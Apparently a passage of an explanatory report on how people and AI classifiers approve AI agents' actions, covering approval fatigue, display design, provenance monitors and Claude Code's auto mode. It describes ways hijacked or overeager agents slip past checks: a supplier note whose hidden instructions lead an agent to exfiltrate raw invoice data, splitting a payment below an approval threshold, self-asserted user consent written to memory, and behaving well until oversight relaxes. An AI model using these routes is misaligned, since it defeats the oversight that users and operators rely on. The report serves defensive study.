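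A lockout limits the number of attempts, but the chance that each one succeeds still depends on the approver. Suppose an agent is locked out after three refusals and the approver misses one harmful request in five. The chance of refusing three in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the adversary has about a 49% chance of getting a harmful request approved before the lockout. Locking the agent out after a single refusal would reduce this to 20%, but an honest agent would then lose access after its first mistake.

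Approving ordinary requests can also tire an approver. On the 97 ordinary tasks, the gateway asked for approval about three times for every four tasks, and the simulated approvers never blocked a task by mistake. To study approval fatigue, Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which the approver became more likely to accept after each prompt. Under their middle assumption about fatigue, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions if the gateway never asked, 35% if it always asked, and 31% if it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking changed when they varied how quickly the approver tired, so a company can't use these numbers to choose a policy.

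Most of that 31% came from sessions where the attack succeeded through an action that the policy allowed without a prompt (25% of all sessions), so fatigue played no part in them. In a scripted payment scenario, the policy required approval only above a certain amount, and the agent took 500 dollars in ten payments of 50 dollars without the approver seeing any of them. This worked every time until Kodathala and colleagues added a limit on the total, which blocked it in every run.

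In another scenario, the agent wrote to its own long-term memory and claimed that the user had asked it to. Under the gateway's policy, that claim was a reason not to ask the user for confirmation, so no card was shown. The outcome again depended on the agent's own claim.

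## Do people stop a harmful request that is displayed truthfully?

Kodathala and colleagues had to guess how often a person would overlook a harmful detail on a correct display. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about automated review in Claude Code reported a measurement with real people, about six in seven of whom approved a plainly dangerous command.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

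Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. A second AI model, used as an automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

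| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, perhaps because some commands were less obviously harmful. The 5% figure is rough because it is based on only six refusals.

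The display showed the dangerous text in every session, so testers who approved a dangerous command either didn't read it or read it and didn't see why they should refuse. The study's results don't fully separate these explanations, but attention clearly played a part. The share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and their understanding of commands is unlikely to have got worse over that time. The automated check blocked a roughly constant share throughout.

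This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many similar requests for approval. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands.

The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, and it used the study to justify the new default. It published no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do real damage.

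Even so, the result is much worse than in the earlier payment example, where the approver accepted only 20% of harmful requests and the gate was worth about 77.5 euros per request. If the approver accepts 86.4% of harmful requests and 97% of harmless ones, the gate is worth about 12 euros per request, while blocking everything is worth 50. For an approver who has already seen 50 prompts, the gate is worth about 3.5 euros.

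Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts. This tells us little on its own, since most commands are harmless and a perfect approver would also accept nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more revealing. They may simply want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does suggest that they read plans and form an opinion about them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the user will get, whereas a permission prompt typically concerns one small step towards it.

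Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts, and a truthful display can't help them stop a request they never see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

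### Seven unwanted actions in a simulated day

People did much better in an experiment that Yan ran the same month. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the user's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, although nobody had hijacked the assistant. The prompts described each action accurately, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

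One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions and let through 94.1% of the required ones. Another group of 35 first set standing rules for four kinds of action, then saw a prompt only when their rules called for one.

| Unwanted action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
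| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The people who decided on every request were clearly reading the prompts. They approved the phone call, which could do little harm, and were most suspicious of the public post. Excluding the phone call, their blocking rate was about 68%.

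But even this group approved about a third of the requests to read private messages or permanently delete a file. The actions were also much milder than a command that wrecks a computer. Some participants may have approved the insurance deliberately because they considered it a good idea.

### Why did the two groups behave so differently?

The number of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gap in refusal rates. Yan's participants saw at most 18, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50. But even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to develop, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17%, more than 40 percentage points below Yan's participants.

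The share of bad requests probably matters more. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 requests were unwanted, so anyone paying attention would soon have learned to expect others. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. After 40 harmless prompts, a person has good reason to think the next one is harmless too, and reading it carefully feels like a waste of time.

A third group in Yan's study provides a partial test of both explanations. A model approved eight of the 18 actions in advance, so people in this group saw only ten prompts, including all seven unwanted actions. This raised the share of bad requests from 39% to 70%. Yet the 44 people in this group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than the people who decided on all 18. Within this range, neither fewer prompts nor a higher share of bad ones seems to have helped. The test provides little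 evidence about what happens when only one request in 50 is bad, which is closer to real use.

Plain wording may also have helped, since "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" needs no interpretation, unlike a shell command. But technical wording can't be the whole explanation, because the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study who saw the exact action with its technical details refused nearly as large a share of unsafe requests as Yan's participants did.

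Like Yan's participants, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers each made 12 decisions, and their only task was to approve or deny requests. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task when the prompt interrupted them. Most real approvers are also interrupted while trying to get something else done, like the bookkeeper who wants the invoice paid.

Differences in stakes are unlikely to explain the gap, because participants in both studies risked nothing of their own. Developers' reports of their own behavior also give little support for the idea that people are more careful when something important is at risk. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, these 65 developers reported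 approving without close review more often than the others did. They may have had other protections in place, and the survey doesn't show what caused the difference.

These studies differ too much to settle the question. The most plausible reading is that people catch a reasonable share of bad requests when reviewing is their job and bad requests are common. They catch very few when prompts interrupt other work and almost all are harmless, which is the situation most AI agents create.

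### Rules that say "ask"

If people review requests poorly in the middle of a task, they might do better by deciding beforehand. For this reason, participants in Yan's study set standing rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

Participants with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unwanted actions than those who approved each action separately (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for the actions and their order. Yan recruited some participants for the standing-rules group alone, after the other groups were complete. Without these later recruits, the gap was 25.0 points.

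The rules mostly postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 said "ask", 16 said "never" and ten said "allow". Here is what became of the 245 unwanted actions proposed to this group:

| Rule covering the action | Actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |

"Never" worked every time, but people seldom chose it. No task in the simulated day required private information, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked two unwanted actions without interfering with any task. Only ten of the 35 participants did so, while 23 chose "ask". Keeping their options open was sensible enough, since they couldn't know in advance what the tasks would require.

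Participants who had set rules then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had set none, which is harder to explain. The wariest participants had probably chosen "never" for some categories and so saw fewer prompts, which would push up the approval rate among the rest. But that can't explain why more unwanted actions went through in total. Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel they had already handled the risk. Yan's data can't confirm this, though participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those whose controls worked worst.

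The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time over a single day once the time spent writing them was included.

### What developers say they look at

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study from late 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. Some look only at the file name or the command.

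Most of these practitioners rely on quick checks of whether the action fits the task, how far its effects reach, whether they could undo it, and whether the agent is working in an isolated environment. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to approve an agent that only reads, and 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. More than half would never give an agent full administrator rights.

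These are good rules, and anyone who applied them would presumably have refused most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The two groups are different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people struggle to keep applying the rules over many prompts. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to finish a piece of work, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards.

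Salerno and colleagues warn against software that treats repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants. Someone who has clicked "allow" 30 times may trust the agent, or may just be tired or in a hurry. A system that learns from those clicks could give the agent standing permission because the user wasn't paying attention.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review their agents' actions carefully. In their survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Developers can study finished code for as long as they want, but to approve a command they have to predict what it will do while they are in the middle of something else, and its effects may never show up in the code.

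Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who hadn't heard of any. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have led them both to hear of more problems and to approve more. This correlation doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, but it gives little reason to expect much from awareness campaigns.

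Developers who inspect diffs, which show the exact lines a change adds or removes, less often gave unthinking approval to destructive commands and requests to read secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. All these answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be reasonable.

### Looking at the display and finding the error

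An approver can miss a harmful request by not looking at it or by looking and not noticing the harm. The two failures need different remedies, but most studies of approval record only the final answer, so they don't show which one occurred.

Early research on phone permissions found that few people looked at permission requests and fewer understood them. In 2012, Android itself accurately displayed the permissions an app wanted just before installation, and users could either accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others installing apps in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during a given installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what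 particular permissions meant.

Experiments with voting machines distinguish more clearly between looking at a display and noticing an error in it. With a ballot-marking device, the voter chooses candidates on a touchscreen and the machine prints a paper ballot, which the voter can check before a scanner counts it. The voter is the approver, and the printout is a truthful display because it shows exactly the votes that will count. If the machine prints a different candidate from the one the voter chose, only the voter can tell.

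For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used real voting machines and 13 races from the city's recent election. Each of the 241 participants received a printed ballot that differed from their choices in one race.

Without any reminder, 40% of participants looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Bernhard and colleagues then tried several ways of getting people to check.

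| What the voters received | Looked at the printout | Reported the error to a poll worker |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 13% | 7% |
| A spoken reminder before voting | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, a statement that the paper is the official record | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, the question whether they had reviewed each selection | 39% | 13% |
| The same statement, plus a written list of candidates to vote for | 100% | 38% |
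| The same question, plus the written list | 95% | 86% |

These groups were small (13 to 31 people in each except the first), so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the pattern is still informative. Neither the sign nor the reminder before voting increased reporting, and 11 of the 30 people who passed the sign never noticed it. Reminders helped when they came after printing, when the voter had something to check.

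When poll workers mentioned that the paper was the official record, nearly everyone looked at it, but only 16% reported the error. The biggest improvement came from combining a reminder with the list, which gave people something to compare the printout with.

*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) measured separately whether voters examine a printed ballot and whether those who do find errors. The 108 participants voted from a list, and their printed ballots had either one vote or 40% of the votes changed. Only 25 people examined the printout, but 19 of them (76%) found an error. Reminders on the screen and from a poll worker raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. Participants were also more likely to examine a ballot with five contests (33%) than one with 40 (14%). A later experiment, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*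 (Kortum, 2022), required participants to compare the printout with their list, and they made four errors across 1,440 contests.

People can therefore check very well if somebody makes them check and gives them a reliable list to check against. This is encouraging for payments, because a bookkeeper can compare the display with the company's own record of the printing firm's account. It is less encouraging for shell commands, because no list exists of the commands an agent should run. The user delegated the task to avoid working that out.

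Checking also takes time. In Bernhard and colleagues' study, participants who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing and submitting the ballot, and those who didn't took 43. If an agent asked for approval 50 times a day, spending 121 seconds on each request would take its user about 100 minutes.

Elections offer some evidence that people do not check properly even when their actual votes are at stake. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks in a real polling place, where half the voters did not inspect their printed ballots. The other half looked at theirs for an average of 3.9 seconds, though the ballot had 18 contests.

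In an election, a few alert voters can warn everyone. Most confirmation steps lack this advantage. For example, only one person sees the bookkeeper's payment, and only once. But even in an election, catching an attack takes more vigilance than people usually show. Bernhard and colleagues calculated that with 1,000 voters per polling place and a margin of 1%, an attack large enough to change the result would produce about 1.25 complaints per polling place if voters corrected a fifth of the altered ballots, and about 20 if they corrected four fifths.

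### Warnings that interrupt

The failure of the sign above the scanner resembles a finding from older research on web browsers. Bernhard and colleagues report that Egelman and others found people were far more likely to heed a warning about a fraudulent website if it interrupted them than if it merely appeared on the screen.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with AI assistants. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine realistic tasks with an assistant that an adversary had compromised. For example, a recruitment assistant recommended a candidate based on a manipulated ranking, and a travel assistant showed an inflated price that made a preferred company look cheaper. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

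| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that stopped the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

The 8.6% figure at the start of the paper covers only participants given the weakest warning. The figure for all participants was 14.1%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the comparison between the warnings is less certain than it looks.

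Unlike Anthropic's testers, the participants in Li and colleagues' study judged finished work instead of approving an action, and they had no independent display of what the assistant was doing. They could open the original documents in some tasks, but mostly they saw the assistant's own output. The low rates therefore show how seldom people see through a false account, and we can't tell from them how the same people would have responded to a true one. Anthropic's testers, however, did about as badly even with the dangerous command in front of them.

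Interrupting people helped most when they could easily check the assistant's work. For cover letters, the share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert. For travel bookings, where checking meant comparing several prices and routes, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. This fits the ballot experiments, in which reminders worked best for people who had a list.

People who missed the deception often trusted the assistant more after seeing the reminders or alerts, apparently because they took these warnings as a sign that the product was well protected. One participant said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A confirmation step could have the same effect if users assume that frequent confirmation requests mean the system is keeping them safe.

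### Repeated login requests and matching numbers

Adversaries can exploit approval fatigue. For example, an adversary who has an employee's password can repeatedly trigger "Approve sign-in?" prompts on the employee's phone, perhaps in the middle of the night.

Each of these notifications is truthful, because somebody really is trying to sign in, and the right answer is always to refuse. But the adversary needs the person to accept only once. A person who refuses each request with a probability of 95% has about a 36% chance of refusing 20 in a row. Some people eventually accept because they want the phone to stop buzzing or because they conclude that the system must be faulty. In September 2022, a contractor for Uber accepted a request after receiving many of them, which let an intruder into the contractor's account.

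Number matching makes it much harder to approve an adversary's login by mistake. The login page shows a short number, which the employee has to type into their phone. An employee who is really signing in can see the number on their own computer. If an adversary started the login, the number is on the adversary's screen, so an annoyed or half-asleep employee doesn't know what to type. A blind guess at a two-digit number would succeed only about once in 100 attempts. The adversary can still fool the employee by calling, pretending to be from technical support and reading out the number.

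The method works because approval now requires information that the approver has only if the request is genuine. If the warning were only printed in larger type, the approver could still click yes just as easily.

Adding number matching to an AI agent's approval prompt would achieve less than it seems to. When the bookkeeper's assistant is hijacked, it usually proposes the harmful payment during a session that the bookkeeper started. The matching number would appear on the bookkeeper's own screen, and typing it would prove only that the bookkeeper was there. The number has to come from the action, as in "what you enter is what you sign". To save typing, the bank could ask the bookkeeper for only the last four digits of the printing firm's account number, taken from the company's supplier records, and refuse the payment if they don't match the payment order. If the order names a stranger's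 account, the digits would almost always differ, and the bank would stop the payment even if the bookkeeper hadn't noticed anything wrong.

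## What does a truthful display of one step leave out?

A user asks an AI agent to reconcile a company's supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and after reading it the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

An independent display of this request would correctly show the email tool, the auditor's address and the file name. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But if the user approves, the auditor will receive the data the user wanted to withhold. Making the user type part of the address wouldn't help, because the address is correct.

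Hossain and colleagues, who devised this example, call it a cumulative authorization failure. An approver can recognise a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, from the pending action alone, but has to connect the action with earlier steps to recognise a cumulative one.

The display looks the same whether report.csv contains totals or raw rows, so for this kind of violation h equals q, just as it did when the approver had only the agent's own description. The user could open the file and would probably notice raw rows. Opening the file helps less if it is long, or if the restriction concerns where a figure came from, since a number copied from a confidential document looks like any other number.

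### A record of where each file came from

Hossain and colleagues' remedy starts with a trusted recorder. It logs every tool call the agent issues, with the actual arguments and effects, and ignores what the agent writes about them. From this log, software builds a map of which files the agent copied or derived from which others, and who gained access to them. When the agent writes a new file, the map follows a simple rule:

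ancestry of the new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ ancestry of input 2 ∪ …

The new file inherits the origins of all its inputs, whether or not the agent used everything in them. This rule is deliberately cautious, so that a sensitive source can't silently drop out of the record. But the agent also has to add up the raw rows to produce genuine totals, so a monitor that checked only origins would flag the file the user asked for. The monitor therefore also has to consider how the agent made the file.

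Before a consequential action, the monitor works out what the action would do given the earlier steps and compares this with the user's restriction. It then returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When the monitor returns it |
|---|---|
| Allowed | The record is complete, and the effect respects the restriction |
| Violation | The record is complete, and the effect breaks the restriction |
| Unknown | The record is too incomplete to decide |

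If the monitor treated gaps in the record as "allowed", an adversary would need only one unrecorded step to get past it. If it treated them as violations, it would flag harmless actions, and approvers would soon learn to ignore it. A separate verdict for gaps lets a company choose how to handle them. Hossain and colleagues blocked unknown actions in their tests, but they suggest passing them to a person with a note of what is missing, since people are most useful in cases the monitor can't decide.

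The approver's screen shows the user's original restriction word for word and the exact pending action, with the tool, file and recipient taken from the record. A statement above the buttons describes the combined consequence, beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The approver can open the recorded events that support it. The statement doesn't label the action a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the restriction.

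### The same requests on four displays

To test this screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and divided them equally among four displays. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

| Display | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
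| Exact action | The description and the tool's actual arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | All of this, plus the user's restriction and every earlier event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Assembled view | The same facts as the full log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Two thirds of the unsafe requests were cumulative. The first two displays showed neither the restriction nor the history, so anyone who refused a cumulative request on those displays was acting on general suspicion.

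Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of arranging them is less certain. After adjustment for task type, task length and request order, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the assembled view than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. This is some evidence for the assembled view, but it doesn't rule out that the view makes no difference. The assembled view also saved about five seconds per decision.

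The two displays each had seven unsafe approvals out of 30 when the violation depended on a chain of several intermediate files. Hossain and colleagues think a single sentence may be too compressed to convey such a chain.

Legitimate approvals fell from 110 out of 120 to 103 as the displays became more informative. Even this small loss can matter a great deal when harmful requests are rare. With the losses and benefits from the payment example, and one harmful request in a thousand, the gate is worth about 41 euros per request with the conventional prompt and 69 with the assembled view, leaving out the approver's time. With one in 10,000, all four displays are worth between 0.3 and 0.7 euros per request, because refusing legitimate work loses nearly as much as blocking harmful requests saves. However, real approvers see far fewer bad requests than these volunteers did, so they would probably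 refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

The consequence statements in the assembled view were always correct, which a real monitor can't guarantee. An approver who relies on such a statement trusts the monitor's account instead of the agent's, and nobody has yet measured whether people would notice an incorrect statement. Hossain and colleagues say this needs to be studied next.

They separately tested how often the monitor is right. Out of 120 actions that broke a restriction, it flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones. Out of 120 harmless actions, it wrongly flagged five. It caught only 60% of the cumulative violations without the links between files, and 64% when part of the record was missing.

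The same monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When an agent based on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B read malicious content, it carried out a forbidden action in 43.3% of runs without blocking and 5.0% with it. For a second small model, the rate fell from 48.3% to 5.8%. With blocking, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded against the first agent in 12 of 120 runs instead of six, so a determined adversary would presumably succeed more often than these averages suggest.

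### When to ask

Hossain and colleagues have the system ask for approval just before an action with outside consequences. A system could instead ask at every step, or once at the start about a plan.

Asking at every step would not have protected the invoice data. The user would have approved reading the invoices, then writing a file, then sending it, because each looks like a normal part of the job. The extra prompts would also have worn down the user's attention before the one that mattered.

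Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a problem of efficiency. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it performed. In one case the agent listed "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. People who noticed a wrong result typically went back to the start, searched for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

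Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model. Suppose the user has just confirmed step i, and the agent performs each later step correctly with a known probability p. The chance that everything is still right at step j is

p(i+1) × p(i+2) × … × p(j)

If the agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, the chance that every step so far is right is 59% after four steps and 34% after eight. Each additional check takes the user time but limits how much work the agent has to redo. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 of 8 and each step takes 20 seconds, a check at the end means redoing seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With a check after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. The model works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected time.

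In an experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. With the model's checks, a task took an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds it took when people checked only at the end. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred them.

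This experiment measured efficiency, not resistance to deception. The simulated agent's mistakes were unintentional, and an adversary could exploit some of the model's assumptions. Once the user confirms a step, the model treats everything before it as correct, so a file of raw rows that passed an early check would not be checked again. Zhou and colleagues also expect the system to ask for confirmation less often as the agent's record improves, so a hijacked agent could behave well until the checks became rare.

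The tasks were also ones where a mistake only wastes time, as when an agent has to refill a shopping cart. Other actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose that future systems include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

They also recommend reviewing the plan before the agent starts, because early errors often come from a goal the user communicated poorly. Users also seem to read plans more critically than single prompts. But the proposer writes the plan, and in the invoice example the agent would have written it before reading the supplier's note. "Reconcile the invoices, write a summary and send it to the auditor" would have been an honest plan, but it fits both the harmless run and the harmful one. Approving a plan adds security only if software then enforces it in enough detail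 to distinguish totals from raw rows.

If the user has time for only one check, the best moment is probably just before the first irreversible step. Refusing then still prevents the harm, and the record already contains everything that led up to that step. The agent may have wasted some work by then, but that matters little compared with a leak. However, the display has to include the relevant history, or the user will see only an acceptable file going to an acceptable recipient.

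### Complete displays that are hard to judge

Even when a display leaves nothing out, the step it shows can be very hard to judge. When a coding agent proposes a change to a program, trusted software can compare the old and new versions and show the reviewer every line added or removed. This display is complete and independent of the agent, but the reviewer still has to work out what the new code will do.

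In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 developers to review a change of about 140 lines that contained a security flaw. One version had a textbook flaw in how it built a database query, and 52 of the 80 developers who saw it (65%) found the problem. The other version accepted a number without checking that it was within sensible limits, and only 14 of 66 (21%) noticed. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) never did.

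A second experiment separated attention from skill more clearly. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers a 160-line change with two flaws. The program logged unencrypted passwords when an error occurred and protected stored passwords with an outdated method.

| Instructions | Found the log file flaw | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 3% | 21% |
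| Review the code for security problems | 46% | 61% |

A single instruction made a large difference, which suggests that many reviewers had the knowledge but were looking for something else. Several said they had concentrated on structure or readability. Still, about half of those looking for security problems missed the log file.

Adding a checklist brought no significant improvement, even when it contained only seven questions, all relevant to the change. A written list did help voters enormously in the ballot experiments, but it contained the right answers, so they only had to compare. Reviewers using a security checklist have to know enough to answer its questions themselves.

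These detection rates are probably higher than most approvers would achieve. Both experiments counted only people who completed every part, and the researchers excluded those who hardly tried. Nobody disguised the flaws, whereas an adversary who controls a coding agent could choose a flaw that reviewers rarely notice.

The changes were also short. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites advice to review at most 200 lines an hour. At that speed, a 160-line change takes 48 minutes and a 5,000-line change takes 25 hours, far longer than people usually spend on an approval prompt. Paul and colleagues compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. According to the summary in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect, and reviews covering more directories were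 less likely to.

Breaking a large change into small ones makes each easier to read, but it can bring back the problem of the invoice file, because a flaw may arise only from how the pieces work together. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in open-source projects, where large changes spread the reviewer's attention across too many files and very small ones may not provide enough context.

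Reviewers who can't fully judge the code may rely on other signs of quality. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. Besides correctness, participants valued a clear explanation of how the fix worked. AI models had written both fixes, but when the researchers later told participants that a person had written one and an AI the other, some switched to the one attributed to a person. The study measured preferences, not whether people spotted bad fixes. Still, an untrusted proposer can supply a clear explanation and may be able to misstate who wrote the code.

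Decisions in real projects give little reason for confidence. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects by August 2025. They ran a scanner on the code before and after each change to find weaknesses that the change had introduced. Among the changes on which the projects had reached a decision, their figures imply the following:

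| Scanner result | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weakness flagged | 51 | 29 | 64% |
| Nothing flagged | 303 | 190 | 61% |

In the earlier notation, h is about 0.64 and q about 0.61, so review did nothing to filter out the changes the scanner flagged. Scanners raise false alarms, and reviewers may have rightly judged some of the flagged code harmless. Projects also rejected many changes for reasons unrelated to security, such as missing tests or stalled discussion.

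## Is a second AI model a better approver than a person?

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic built auto mode, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews Claude Code's risky actions. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In the study with 1,053 testers, this reviewer caught many more dangerous commands than people did, and it doesn't get tired. But it has no access to what a user meant but didn't write, and it may be wrong about the same things as the agent.

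### What the reviewer reads

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which auto mode handles an action. The user's rules come first, and can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Claude Code then allows most read-only actions and most edits in the working folder without review. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

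The classifier sees the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's comments on those calls or what the tools returned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the comments are left out because an agent could use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. Prompt injections enter through tool outputs, such as web pages and files, so withholding those outputs from the classifier keeps injections from reaching it directly.

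A model approver, like a human one, therefore needs evidence that the proposer didn't write. The 15 models that Kodathala and colleagues tested caught far more harmful requests when they had such evidence. The agent does write its tool calls, but it can't misstate them without changing the action, because the tool call is what will run.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it did worse on real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

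Keeping the proposer's words away from the approver is harder when agents delegate. Claude can give part of a task to a subagent, which takes its instructions from Claude instead of the user. Those instructions would look like a user's request to a classifier that monitored only the subagent, so everything in them would seem authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier review the assignment before the subagent starts. Similarly, Claude Code ignores auto mode settings stored in a project's own folder because, Anthropic explains, a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own exceptions.

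Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. But a block works the same way if somebody has hijacked the agent or the agent is pursuing a goal of its own. AI control researchers also assume that a model may be hostile, and they rely on separately trusted checks.

### What it may not approve, and when it asks a person

The classifier is never allowed to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user has asked for it. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Companies can add "hard deny" rules of this kind. A sufficiently specific request overrides most of the other rules. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

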